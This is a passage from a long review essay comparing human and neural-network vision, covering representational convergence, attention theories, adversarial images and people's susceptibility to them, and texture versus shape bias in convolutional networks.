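Huh and colleagues explain the trend by the number of solutions available. Each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain for a network that must handle many tasks, and a larger network is more likely to find the best of them. Brains face many of the same tasks in the same world, so they should develop similar representations. Huh and colleagues base this last step on earlier comparisons with brains, including the one by Yamins and colleagues.

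The agreement between vision and language models turned out to be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. In a collection that small, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of pairs, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, and the models still agreed on broad categories. Agreement between models trained on the same type of data stayed stable as the collection grew.

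Koepke and colleagues also found that the benefit of stronger language models levels off in recent models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that this benefit continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, agreement between a vision model and a language model stays well below agreement between two models of the same type.

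The measurements are also disputed. Larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores whatever they have learned. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to find the score expected without any real correspondence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the upward trend in measures of overall similarity, but not in measures that compare neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the trend may have disappeared because the correction was applied to the highest score across layers, so overall convergence remains an open question.

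A high score can also come from a network's design, without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, untrained networks scored 0.864 on a measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this uncertainty with the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a network enters the same internal state whenever it receives a picture of a dog or a fluffy rug. The state might represent dogs, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a rug. Two networks could match perfectly in which pictures they treat as similar even if both were responding to fur rather than to dogs.

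The most secure finding that bears on the comparison with people is that capable vision networks resemble one another. This is compatible with a difference in kind, because the networks may be converging on a solution that people do not use. Supporters of the convergence hypothesis need direct comparisons with human vision to rule that out.

### What a single sweep leaves undone

DiCarlo and colleagues limited the scope of their own account in 2012. They wrote that finding a figure in a crowded "Where's Waldo?" picture, or looking for an object over several fixations, almost surely requires eye movements or feedback. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* likewise treats core recognition as one important part of primate vision. Psychologists and neuroscientists had already proposed theories of the visual processing outside that scope.

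Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers simple properties such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, in separate maps. The maps show that red, green, an X and a T are present, but not which colour belongs to which letter. Joining them requires attention to select one location at a time, with or without an eye movement. On this theory, a single sweep cannot reliably combine separate properties into objects when several objects are present.

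Treisman and Gelade tested the idea by asking people to search displays of up to 30 letters. When the target had a unique colour or shape, extra letters barely slowed the search. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, each extra letter added about 29 ms if the target was there and 67 ms if it was not. The ratio is roughly two to one, as expected if people check letters one at a time and stop when they find the target, on average about halfway through.

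Rising search times do not prove that people check items one by one, because a parallel process that divides a limited capacity among more items would also slow down. Some combinations of features also do not seem to need focused attention. In *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* (Li, VanRullen and colleagues, 2002), people doing a demanding letter task at the centre of the screen could still tell whether a photograph off to the side contained an animal, but they could not tell a half-red, half-green disc from its mirror image.

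Shimon Ullman's *Visual Routines* (1984) proposes that the visual system judges spatial relations by first describing the scene in parallel and then applying a sequence of basic operations to that description. To judge whether a cross lies inside a winding closed curve, for example, it might shift its focus to the cross and spread a kind of colouring outwards from there, stopping at any line. If the colouring reaches the edge of the picture, the cross is outside. Other operations trace a line or mark a place already visited.

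According to Ullman, a single sweep cannot establish the unlimited variety of spatial relations that people can judge, because it would have to work them all out in advance. One such relation is whether a cross lies inside a closed curve, which can be judged by colouring outward from the cross and seeing whether the colour reaches the edge of the picture. In a convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters, the colouring can spread by one pixel per layer, so a winding corridor 300 pixels long needs about 300 layers to colour. A recurrent network can reuse a single layer 300 times. One shortcut is to draw a straight line from the cross to the edge and count how often it crosses the curve, since an odd number means that the cross is inside. But this fails if the line also crosses other curves.

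Lamme and Roelfsema, who described the feedforward and recurrent modes of vision in 2000, proposed a basis in the brain for such operations. In their account, the first sweep can group only those combinations of features for which the brain already has suitable connections, and recurrent processing has to group many of the others. When monkeys mentally traced a curve, V1 neurons that responded to that curve increased their activity only after more than 200 ms, long after their first response to the picture. The proposal could also explain Li and colleagues' result. People have seen enough animals to have connections that detect them quickly, but they have had little reason to develop any for discs with red on the left and green on the right.

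How strict these limits are depends on the size of the system. Suppose objects can have ten colours, ten shapes, ten textures and ten directions of motion. For each location, separate maps need 40 units, while one unit for every combination would take 10,000. A very large feedforward network could include many of these units, and someone who thinks the difference is one of degree can point out that only some combinations matter in practice. Ullman would reply that people can judge relations they have never met before. However, his argument does not apply to all machines, because a network with loops, or one that can examine a picture in several steps, is not limited to a single sweep.

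### Where the three views part

High accuracy on ordinary photographs fits all three views. The views differ on whether better training should shrink the gap between people and networks, and on whether the gap should depend on how long people look and how many steps the task requires. The table applies these expectations to six kinds of evidence, beginning with adversarial images, which have been altered by small, calculated changes that make a network change its answer.

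| Evidence | Difference in kind | Difference of degree | Difference after the first glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | People remain unaffected even at a glance, and networks remain vulnerable after better training. | Better training makes networks less vulnerable, and fair tests reveal some effect on people. | The images mislead people who see them briefly, and more viewing time corrects the mistake. |
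| Texture | Networks keep relying on texture because of how they are built. | Different training images lead networks to rely on shape. | People also rely on rough, texture-like information at first, and use the arrangement of parts later. |
| Error patterns | Networks become more accurate but still fail on different images from people. | Errors become more alike as networks improve. | Errors match best when people see each image briefly. |
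| Feedback | Adding loops to a network that labels photographs leaves the main gap in place. | Loops save time or connections, but a larger feedforward network can do the same work. | Loops help little with clear, single objects and a lot with hidden or crowded ones. |
| Serial tasks | More training does not help unless the network gains an ability it lacks, such as acting or representing relations. | Performance improves steadily with size and training. | Networks fail as the number of steps grows, and recover if they can work in steps. |
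| Legibility of visualisations | Faithful images of a network's features stay unreadable, and readable ones owe their clarity to added constraints. | Images become easier to read as networks become more like people. | Images of simple features and familiar objects are readable, but no single image can show a process with several steps. |

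## Adversarial images and the features people do not notice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a network can recognise a photograph correctly and then give an absurd answer after pixel changes that people can hardly see. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a convolutional network, labelled them all ostriches. Such adversarial images seem to show that networks see very differently from people, but that conclusion depends on what information the network gets from the alterations and whether people really get none. For several years, hardly anyone tested whether people do.

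### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give that label. Their search used the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient.

Random changes fool networks far less effectively than calculated ones. In tests with handwritten digits, random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits left accuracy at 51%, while a calculated change about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Images altered to fool one small network also fooled another, with fewer units, 20.3% of the time, whereas stronger random noise never did. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on a separate set of examples, so the weakness was not specific to one training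 run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights *wᵢ*, and suppose nobody may change any input by more than a small amount *ε*. The most damaging change raises every input that has a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every input that has a negative weight by *ε*. All the effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

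shift = *ε* × Σ*ᵢ* |*wᵢ*|

The photograph of the market stall has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. Changing every input by one step can then shift the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, if all the changes push the score in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. If the score is the network's lead for "dog" over "cat", the shift of 5.9 would be enough to reverse a lead of 5, which on the usual scale means odds of about 150 to 1.

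A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that common designs behave almost like one, because such networks are easier to train. Their "fast gradient sign method" treats the network as linear near a given photograph and moves every input by *ε* in whichever direction increases the error:

change = *ε* × sign(gradient of the error)

One such step made a network label an image of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On handwritten digits, with a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel, the method raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Goodfellow and his co-authors then tried adversarial training, which adds such images to the training set with their correct labels, and the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate above 86%.

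Later work showed that this linear account is not strictly true. A network built from common components divides the space of possible images into regions and acts as a single weighted sum within each one. If the linear account were strictly true, a photograph and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's behaviour changes more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. A network can still respond in a roughly linear way overall across many regions.

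*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proved that a gradient step also produces adversarial images for fully connected networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about dogs or ostriches, so its adversarial images cannot result from a learned, nonhuman way of recognizing them. The existence of adversarial images is therefore weak evidence about what a trained network has learned, and stronger evidence has to come from the patterns added to the images.

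### Patterns that predict a label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and that networks learn them because ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps. Such training does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

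Their definitions use two categories, which could be dogs (*y* = +1) and cats (*y* = −1). A feature *f* assigns a number to every image, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[*y* × *f*(*x*)] > 0

where E stands for the average over all images *x*. A useful feature is also robust if it still points the right way after an opponent has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

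E[min over *δ* of *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but small changes can make it indicate the wrong answer. Suppose snout length has an average of 0.6 and the permitted changes can lower that average to 0.5. The feature is robust because it still indicates the right animal. But if a faint pattern in the fur has an average of 0.4 and the permitted changes can lower it to −0.5, the pattern can end up indicating the wrong animal.

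Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such patterns by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though a person would still plainly see a dog. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every dog a cat. They trained a new network only on these images and then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

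| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with randomly chosen labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random labels, the alterations might leave a little visible information about the new category in the image, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. Under the fixed rule, everything visible points to the wrong answer, so a network that had learned from snouts and ears would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. The 43.7% score must come from patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped in the test.

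The same idea explains why adversarial images made for one network can also fool another. If two networks learn similar faint patterns from similar photographs, a change that reverses the patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the relabelled images.

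They also did the reverse and built a training set that contained mostly robust features. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the photograph. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images showed considerable resistance to adversarial changes. Changing the training data can therefore reduce vulnerability without adding anything to the network's design. Someone who thinks human and network vision differ only in degree would predict this, although the philosopher Cameron Buckner notes that removing non-robust features also made the networks less accurate on natural images.

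Some adversarial images do not fit this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that neither fooled other networks nor helped a new network learn anything useful when it was trained on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. A network's strange answer therefore may or may not reflect a real pattern in the photographs that people overlook.

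### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepted that many non-robust features predict labels but doubted that this makes them real properties of the objects. Buckner proposed that some of the networks' responses might be artefacts, which carry information but arise from the way a system processes its input. Researchers had first treated these responses as noise, and the relabelling experiment then made them look like signal.

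A lens flare is an artefact of this kind. A viewer can use it to work out where the sun was and how bright it was, but the scene contained no row of coloured discs, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun. Flares don't mislead people, because people know how they arise. We have no comparable knowledge of the patterns inside networks, so a network might use a pattern that predicts "dog" well but gets much of its form from how the network combines pixels.

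Buckner also warned against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so they may see real contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to us. To tell real patterns from artefacts, he suggested finding out which design choices produce a pattern, checking whether very different methods detect it, and testing whether acting on it changes anything in the world.

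The results on transfer between networks partly satisfy the check across methods, but the networks had much in common, including similar photographs and training, so they could share an artefact. The test by intervention is hard to apply to labelled pictures, because altering a faint pattern in a photograph does not change the dog that was photographed. Buckner's distinction leaves open how many non-robust features belong to the world, but it shows why accuracy on new photographs cannot settle the question.

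Buckner, like Ilyas and colleagues, describes non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. The mathematical definition requires only that a small change can reverse them. People might be sensitive to some of these patterns without noticing, which researchers can test by showing them altered images.

### Altered images at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to fool people with images designed to fool neural networks. They designed the images against ten convolutional networks at once, since an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the networks could not use fine detail that a person looking at the middle of the picture could not see.

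The 38 participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Each picture appeared for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions, followed by a high-contrast mask to limit recurrent processing. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which made them visible but too weak to change what people saw when they had plenty of time.

To test whether altered pictures were harder to identify simply because they were messier, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of disturbance the same, but the pattern's parts no longer lined up with the animal's.

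| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate with the alteration than without | Less accurate with the alteration than with its upside-down version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the intended answer more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. Loss of image quality cannot explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was significant in faster responses but not in slower ones.

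People were much harder to fool than networks. The same altered images fooled two networks, neither of which was used to make them, between 57% and 89% of the time. The upside-down versions changed those networks' answers less than 1.5% of the time.

These results fit the view that people and networks resemble each other during the first glance and differ afterwards. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that recurrent processing might protect people who have more time, but allowed that people with unlimited time might remain vulnerable to changes that a feedforward network is ill suited to find. Their evidence about long viewing was informal. They judged the pictures themselves and emailed 13 participants about one picture of a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake. Longer viewing also lets people move their eyes and collect more detail, so the experiment cannot show that recurrent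 processing is the cause of the difference.

### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) let people look at each image for as long as they liked and asked them to think like a machine and guess which label a network had given it. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 participants in total. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns rather than altered photographs, which a network confidently labelled as a bagel or a pinwheel. Some looked like coloured television static.

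When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When they saw all 48 labels at once, 88% still did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks rely on some of the same visual features, or at least can do so.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected to counting how many people beat chance. With 48 labels, a person counted as beating chance by agreeing with the network on only two of the 48 images, and 45% of blindfolded participants would have done so. They reanalysed the data to find the average share of images on which people chose the network's label.

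| What people judged | Answers to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with some pixels changed | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
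| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface, seen from three sides | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network was above chance in every test but mostly modest, and it depended heavily on a few images. One fooling image labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chainlink fence. On 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

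Dujmović and his co-authors suspected that people were making educated guesses from superficial clues such as colour, so they ran a version of the experiment in which those clues did not help. A network had labelled a bright orange curve "volcano", and people had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can involve something orange and curved. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. The network was more than 99% confident in its label, although it could choose from all of these alternatives and hundreds of others. In another experiment, Dujmović and his co-authors replaced the fooling images with others that the same method had produced for the same categories, and agreement fell below chance. With some other kinds of fooling image, people did no better than chance.

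Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. They doubted that their participants recognised objects in the patterns, and pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The output of a network that must pick from a fixed list cannot reflect that difference. This is a fair point about the network's task, but it doesn't show that people and networks use the same features. Dujmović and his co-authors' experiments suggest that people can often find some resemblance once they know the options, but are usually undecided about patterns that a network classifies with confidence.

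These experiments also provide little evidence about changes too small to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They noted that many such changes are too slight for a monitor to display, and suggested that people might miss the gibbon because of the limits of the eye. If so, the panda example shows a difference in acuity rather than in how people and networks recognise animals.

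Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took the opposite approach, making large, obvious changes to photographs while keeping the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, one network still gave every altered picture its original label with almost complete confidence, even where coloured noise had replaced the object. A second network, which had not been used to make the changes, was right only 48.5% of the time. Borji used this second network as a rough substitute for human viewers, and a pilot study with five people gave broadly consistent results.

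Tests on a second network suggest that these images depend on the particular network used. The second network kept the original label for about 97% of altered handwritten digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of ImageNet photographs. So when the pictures were complicated, what remained was enough for one network but usually not for another, and presumably not for people either. This makes it harder to argue that machines share a single way of seeing that is foreign to us, although five viewers are too few to measure how much people can still recognise.

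### Attacking a brain through a stand-in

In the experiments on people described so far, researchers used networks to calculate the images. They had to, as Elsayed and colleagues pointed out, because the usual methods require the weights of the system under attack. A computer can quickly calculate a network's gradient for all 150,528 inputs of a photograph, but nobody can calculate this for a brain.

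To measure a person's gradient directly by changing one input at a time, researchers would need about 10,000 trials per input to detect a change from 50% to 51% in how often the person answers "cat". Testing every input would take 1.5 billion trials, or about 48 years at one per second without a break. Changing many pixels together would take far fewer trials but give only a rough estimate. The person's memory and attention would also change during the trials, whereas a network's weights can stay fixed.

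This asymmetry makes the usual comparison unfair. Researchers test a network on images designed to fool that network, but test people on images designed to fool a substitute model, then conclude that people are more robust. Networks also look robust when the images were designed to fool a different model. Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits fooled the network they were made for every time, but fooled another network only 20.3% of the time.

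A fairer test gives the same altered images to people and to a network that was not used to make them. In such a test with Elsayed and colleagues' images, the changes fooled the new networks more than half the time, while people with enough time generally resisted them. But the new networks shared their general design and training photographs with the ten used to make the images, so they resembled those ten much more than a person does. The comparison supports a real difference in vulnerability but doesn't show how large it is.

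Networks that better approximate human vision should be better at finding small image changes that alter what people see. Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that the same alterations could influence both networks' classifications and people's choices, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial images to calculate small changes that strongly altered which category people saw, in the intended direction. Changes calculated with ordinary networks did not have this effect. They call the results "wormholes" because a small change to a picture leads people to see a very different category.

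They describe their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds, since even their networks only approximate the brain. The result is the strongest evidence in this section against the idea that people are immune to small calculated changes. People seemed robust partly because the attacks were badly aimed. The result also gives some support to the view that networks and people differ in degree, because training that made networks harder to fool also made them better guides to human perception. It does not show that a perfectly aimed attack would make people as easy to fool as an ordinary network.

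Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar observation. He had designed a classifier that resists attack by combining several resolutions and many layers of a network. When he limited changes to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the attacks that succeeded often seemed to change what people saw as well. He showed two of these images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers. Most people called an altered house a road, and they consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. This is weak evidence, because he showed only two images and the audience members could hear one another. However, the changes were only a quarter as large as those in Elsayed and colleagues' study, and the audience was not limited to a 63 ms glimpse.

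Such cases make it hard to define a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the original picture, and they assumed that small changes do not alter the true category. If people who look carefully at the altered picture see a road, one could say that the alteration fooled them, or that it turned the image into a picture of a road. If careful viewers are right by definition, no alteration can fool them. Fort concludes that robustness tests should not automatically count an answer against a network when people would give the same one.

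### Recording neurons and learning from people's answers

Recording from the brain can avoid part of the asymmetry. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo and colleagues (2022) searched for small image changes that disturb the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Their results suggest that such changes exist for every site they recorded and near any starting image. Individual units in adversarially trained networks were more stable than the neurons.

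Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox, because monkeys and people seem to see reliably. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (2022) replied that fragile neurons need not make perception fragile, because many neurons together represent an object. A change to the image that disturbs one neuron may not affect most of the others, so a weighted sum of several hundred neurons' responses might barely shift.

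The linear account also allows the opposite outcome. A change aimed at the whole sum could push each neuron slightly in the harmful direction, and these small effects would add up as they do across pixels. We cannot tell from experiments on single sites which outcome occurs. But those experiments do show that sensitivity to small calculated changes is not unique to artificial units, which removes one argument for a difference in kind.

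Guo and colleagues suggested testing behaviour in the same iterative way, using people's responses to guide the search for images. Wei and colleagues have since taken a step in that direction. They generated handwritten digits near the boundaries between a network's categories, such as between 3 and 7, and used an image generator to keep them looking natural. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 participants. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers matched the one or two digits the researchers had aimed for.

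One network's uncertainty about an image initially had a correlation of only 0.08 with how much people disagreed about it. Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74. The network's original boundaries could therefore be used to produce ambiguous digits, but they poorly predicted which ones people would find most ambiguous. Wei and colleagues then adapted networks to individual participants and used pairs of these networks to create images intended to make two people give different answers. These images divided the two people more often than randomly chosen ones did.

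Given enough of a person's answers, a stand-in can learn where that person's judgement is unstable. But so far the method has mostly produced new digits that were ambiguous from the start. To find out how small a change can mislead someone who is free to look around the image, researchers would have to apply the method to clear photographs, limit the size of the changes and give people unlimited time.

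## Texture, shape and how reliance on them is measured

Networks can learn from patterns too faint for people to notice, but texture, such as a dog's fur, is easy to see. People still name animals and objects mostly by shape. Offert and Bell linked the strange visualisations of convolutional networks to a reliance on texture. Much of the evidence for that reliance comes from one test, which other researchers have criticised on several grounds.

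### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers used to think. They used pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. In one, a cat has the skin of an Indian elephant. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" its highest score, 63.9%.

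The pictures came from style transfer, a method for redrawing one picture in the style of another. A computer passes a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin through a trained network and records the activations. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step to meet two goals. The new picture should produce activations like the cat's at each position in a deep layer, which keeps the outline roughly in place. It should also match the elephant skin in how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

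*Gᵢⱼ* = Σ*ₚ* *aᵢ*(*p*) × *aⱼ*(*p*)

Here *aᵢ*(*p*) is the output of filter *i* at position *p*. The sum covers every position, so it captures which patterns occur together in the skin but not where.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised correctly on their own. Ten people saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a noise mask to limit feedback in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The researchers counted the answers that matched the shape (*nₛ*) and those that matched the texture (*nₜ*), and calculated

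shape bias = *nₛ* / (*nₛ* + *nₜ*)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other convolutional networks. Another group of people still gave many shape answers when told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

The researchers then redrew every photograph in ImageNet, the networks' training set, in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A dog might now have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer helped to identify it, but its outline mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

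A control experiment confirmed that the repainting had removed useful texture. A network that could see only 9 by 9 pixels at a time had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones. The score of a full ResNet-50, trained and tested on each collection in the same way, fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias came from ImageNet and not from the networks' design. A network can label ImageNet photographs quite well from texture alone, so training on them does little to make it learn more.

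A weakness of the shape bias formula is that it ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a network that recognises the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with another that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as much as the first. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape.

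### What moves the score

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of the bias in ordinary training practice. Networks usually train on random crops, which may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of a dog's flank shows fur but no outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and also raised it in three other networks.

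They also blurred some training photographs, distorted their colours and added noise, which resembles the variation people see in everyday light and weather. The effects of these changes added up, and each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
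| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training for three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Most of this gain reflects a real increase in shape answers, which more than tripled. But the score would still have reached 33% if shape answers had stayed at 11.7% and only texture answers had fallen.

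The network's training goal mattered less. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to work out which way up a picture was, without category labels. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels. The formula can mislead here, because nearly all of that increase came from recognising fewer textures. Texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. Another label-free method, SimCLR, teaches a network to respond similarly to differently distorted versions of the same photograph. It gave a shape bias of 37.0%, but training on labels with the same distortions gave 40.4%, so the distortions probably mattered more than the goal.

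Changes in architecture also had small effects. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with self-attention over nearby positions gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network. Hermann and her co-authors then tested the CORnet networks, whose designers modelled them on the ventral stream. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections, had a shape bias of 36.7%, but CORnet-S, which had the highest Brain-Score, had one of only 20.3%. This supports the warning by Bowers and colleagues that a network can predict neural recordings well while relying on different cues from those people use.

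Texture-biased networks still contain information about shape. A simple classifier using the activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of the pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and the texture in 65.6% (chance was 6.25%). AlexNet's later layers lost some of the shape information. In Firestone's terms, the network had more competence with shape than its performance suggested.

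Size alone does not remove the texture bias, since Geirhos and colleagues also found it in a network with 152 layers. But Hermann and her co-authors compared 16 accurate networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to tell categories apart, have a much stronger shape bias than traditional convolutional networks. The preference for shape or texture varies greatly from one kind of object to another.

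Language can also shift the preference. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained vision networks so that categories with similar descriptions produced similar activations, and the networks came to rely more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that users can change the balance in vision-language models by asking for shape or texture, although the models rarely reverse their usual preference completely. People responded similarly when Geirhos and colleagues asked them for textures. A vision-language model's score therefore depends partly on how it interprets the question.

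A higher shape bias can reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters sampled points further apart and so covered a wider area. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Many breeds have similar outlines, and coats help to tell them apart.

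### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) contradicted Geirhos and colleagues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raising three objections to the original test. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also applies the texture to the background, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the object does. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

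One of the original control experiments supports the objection about the background. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. But they considered these results harder to interpret because the pictures separated shape from texture less clearly.

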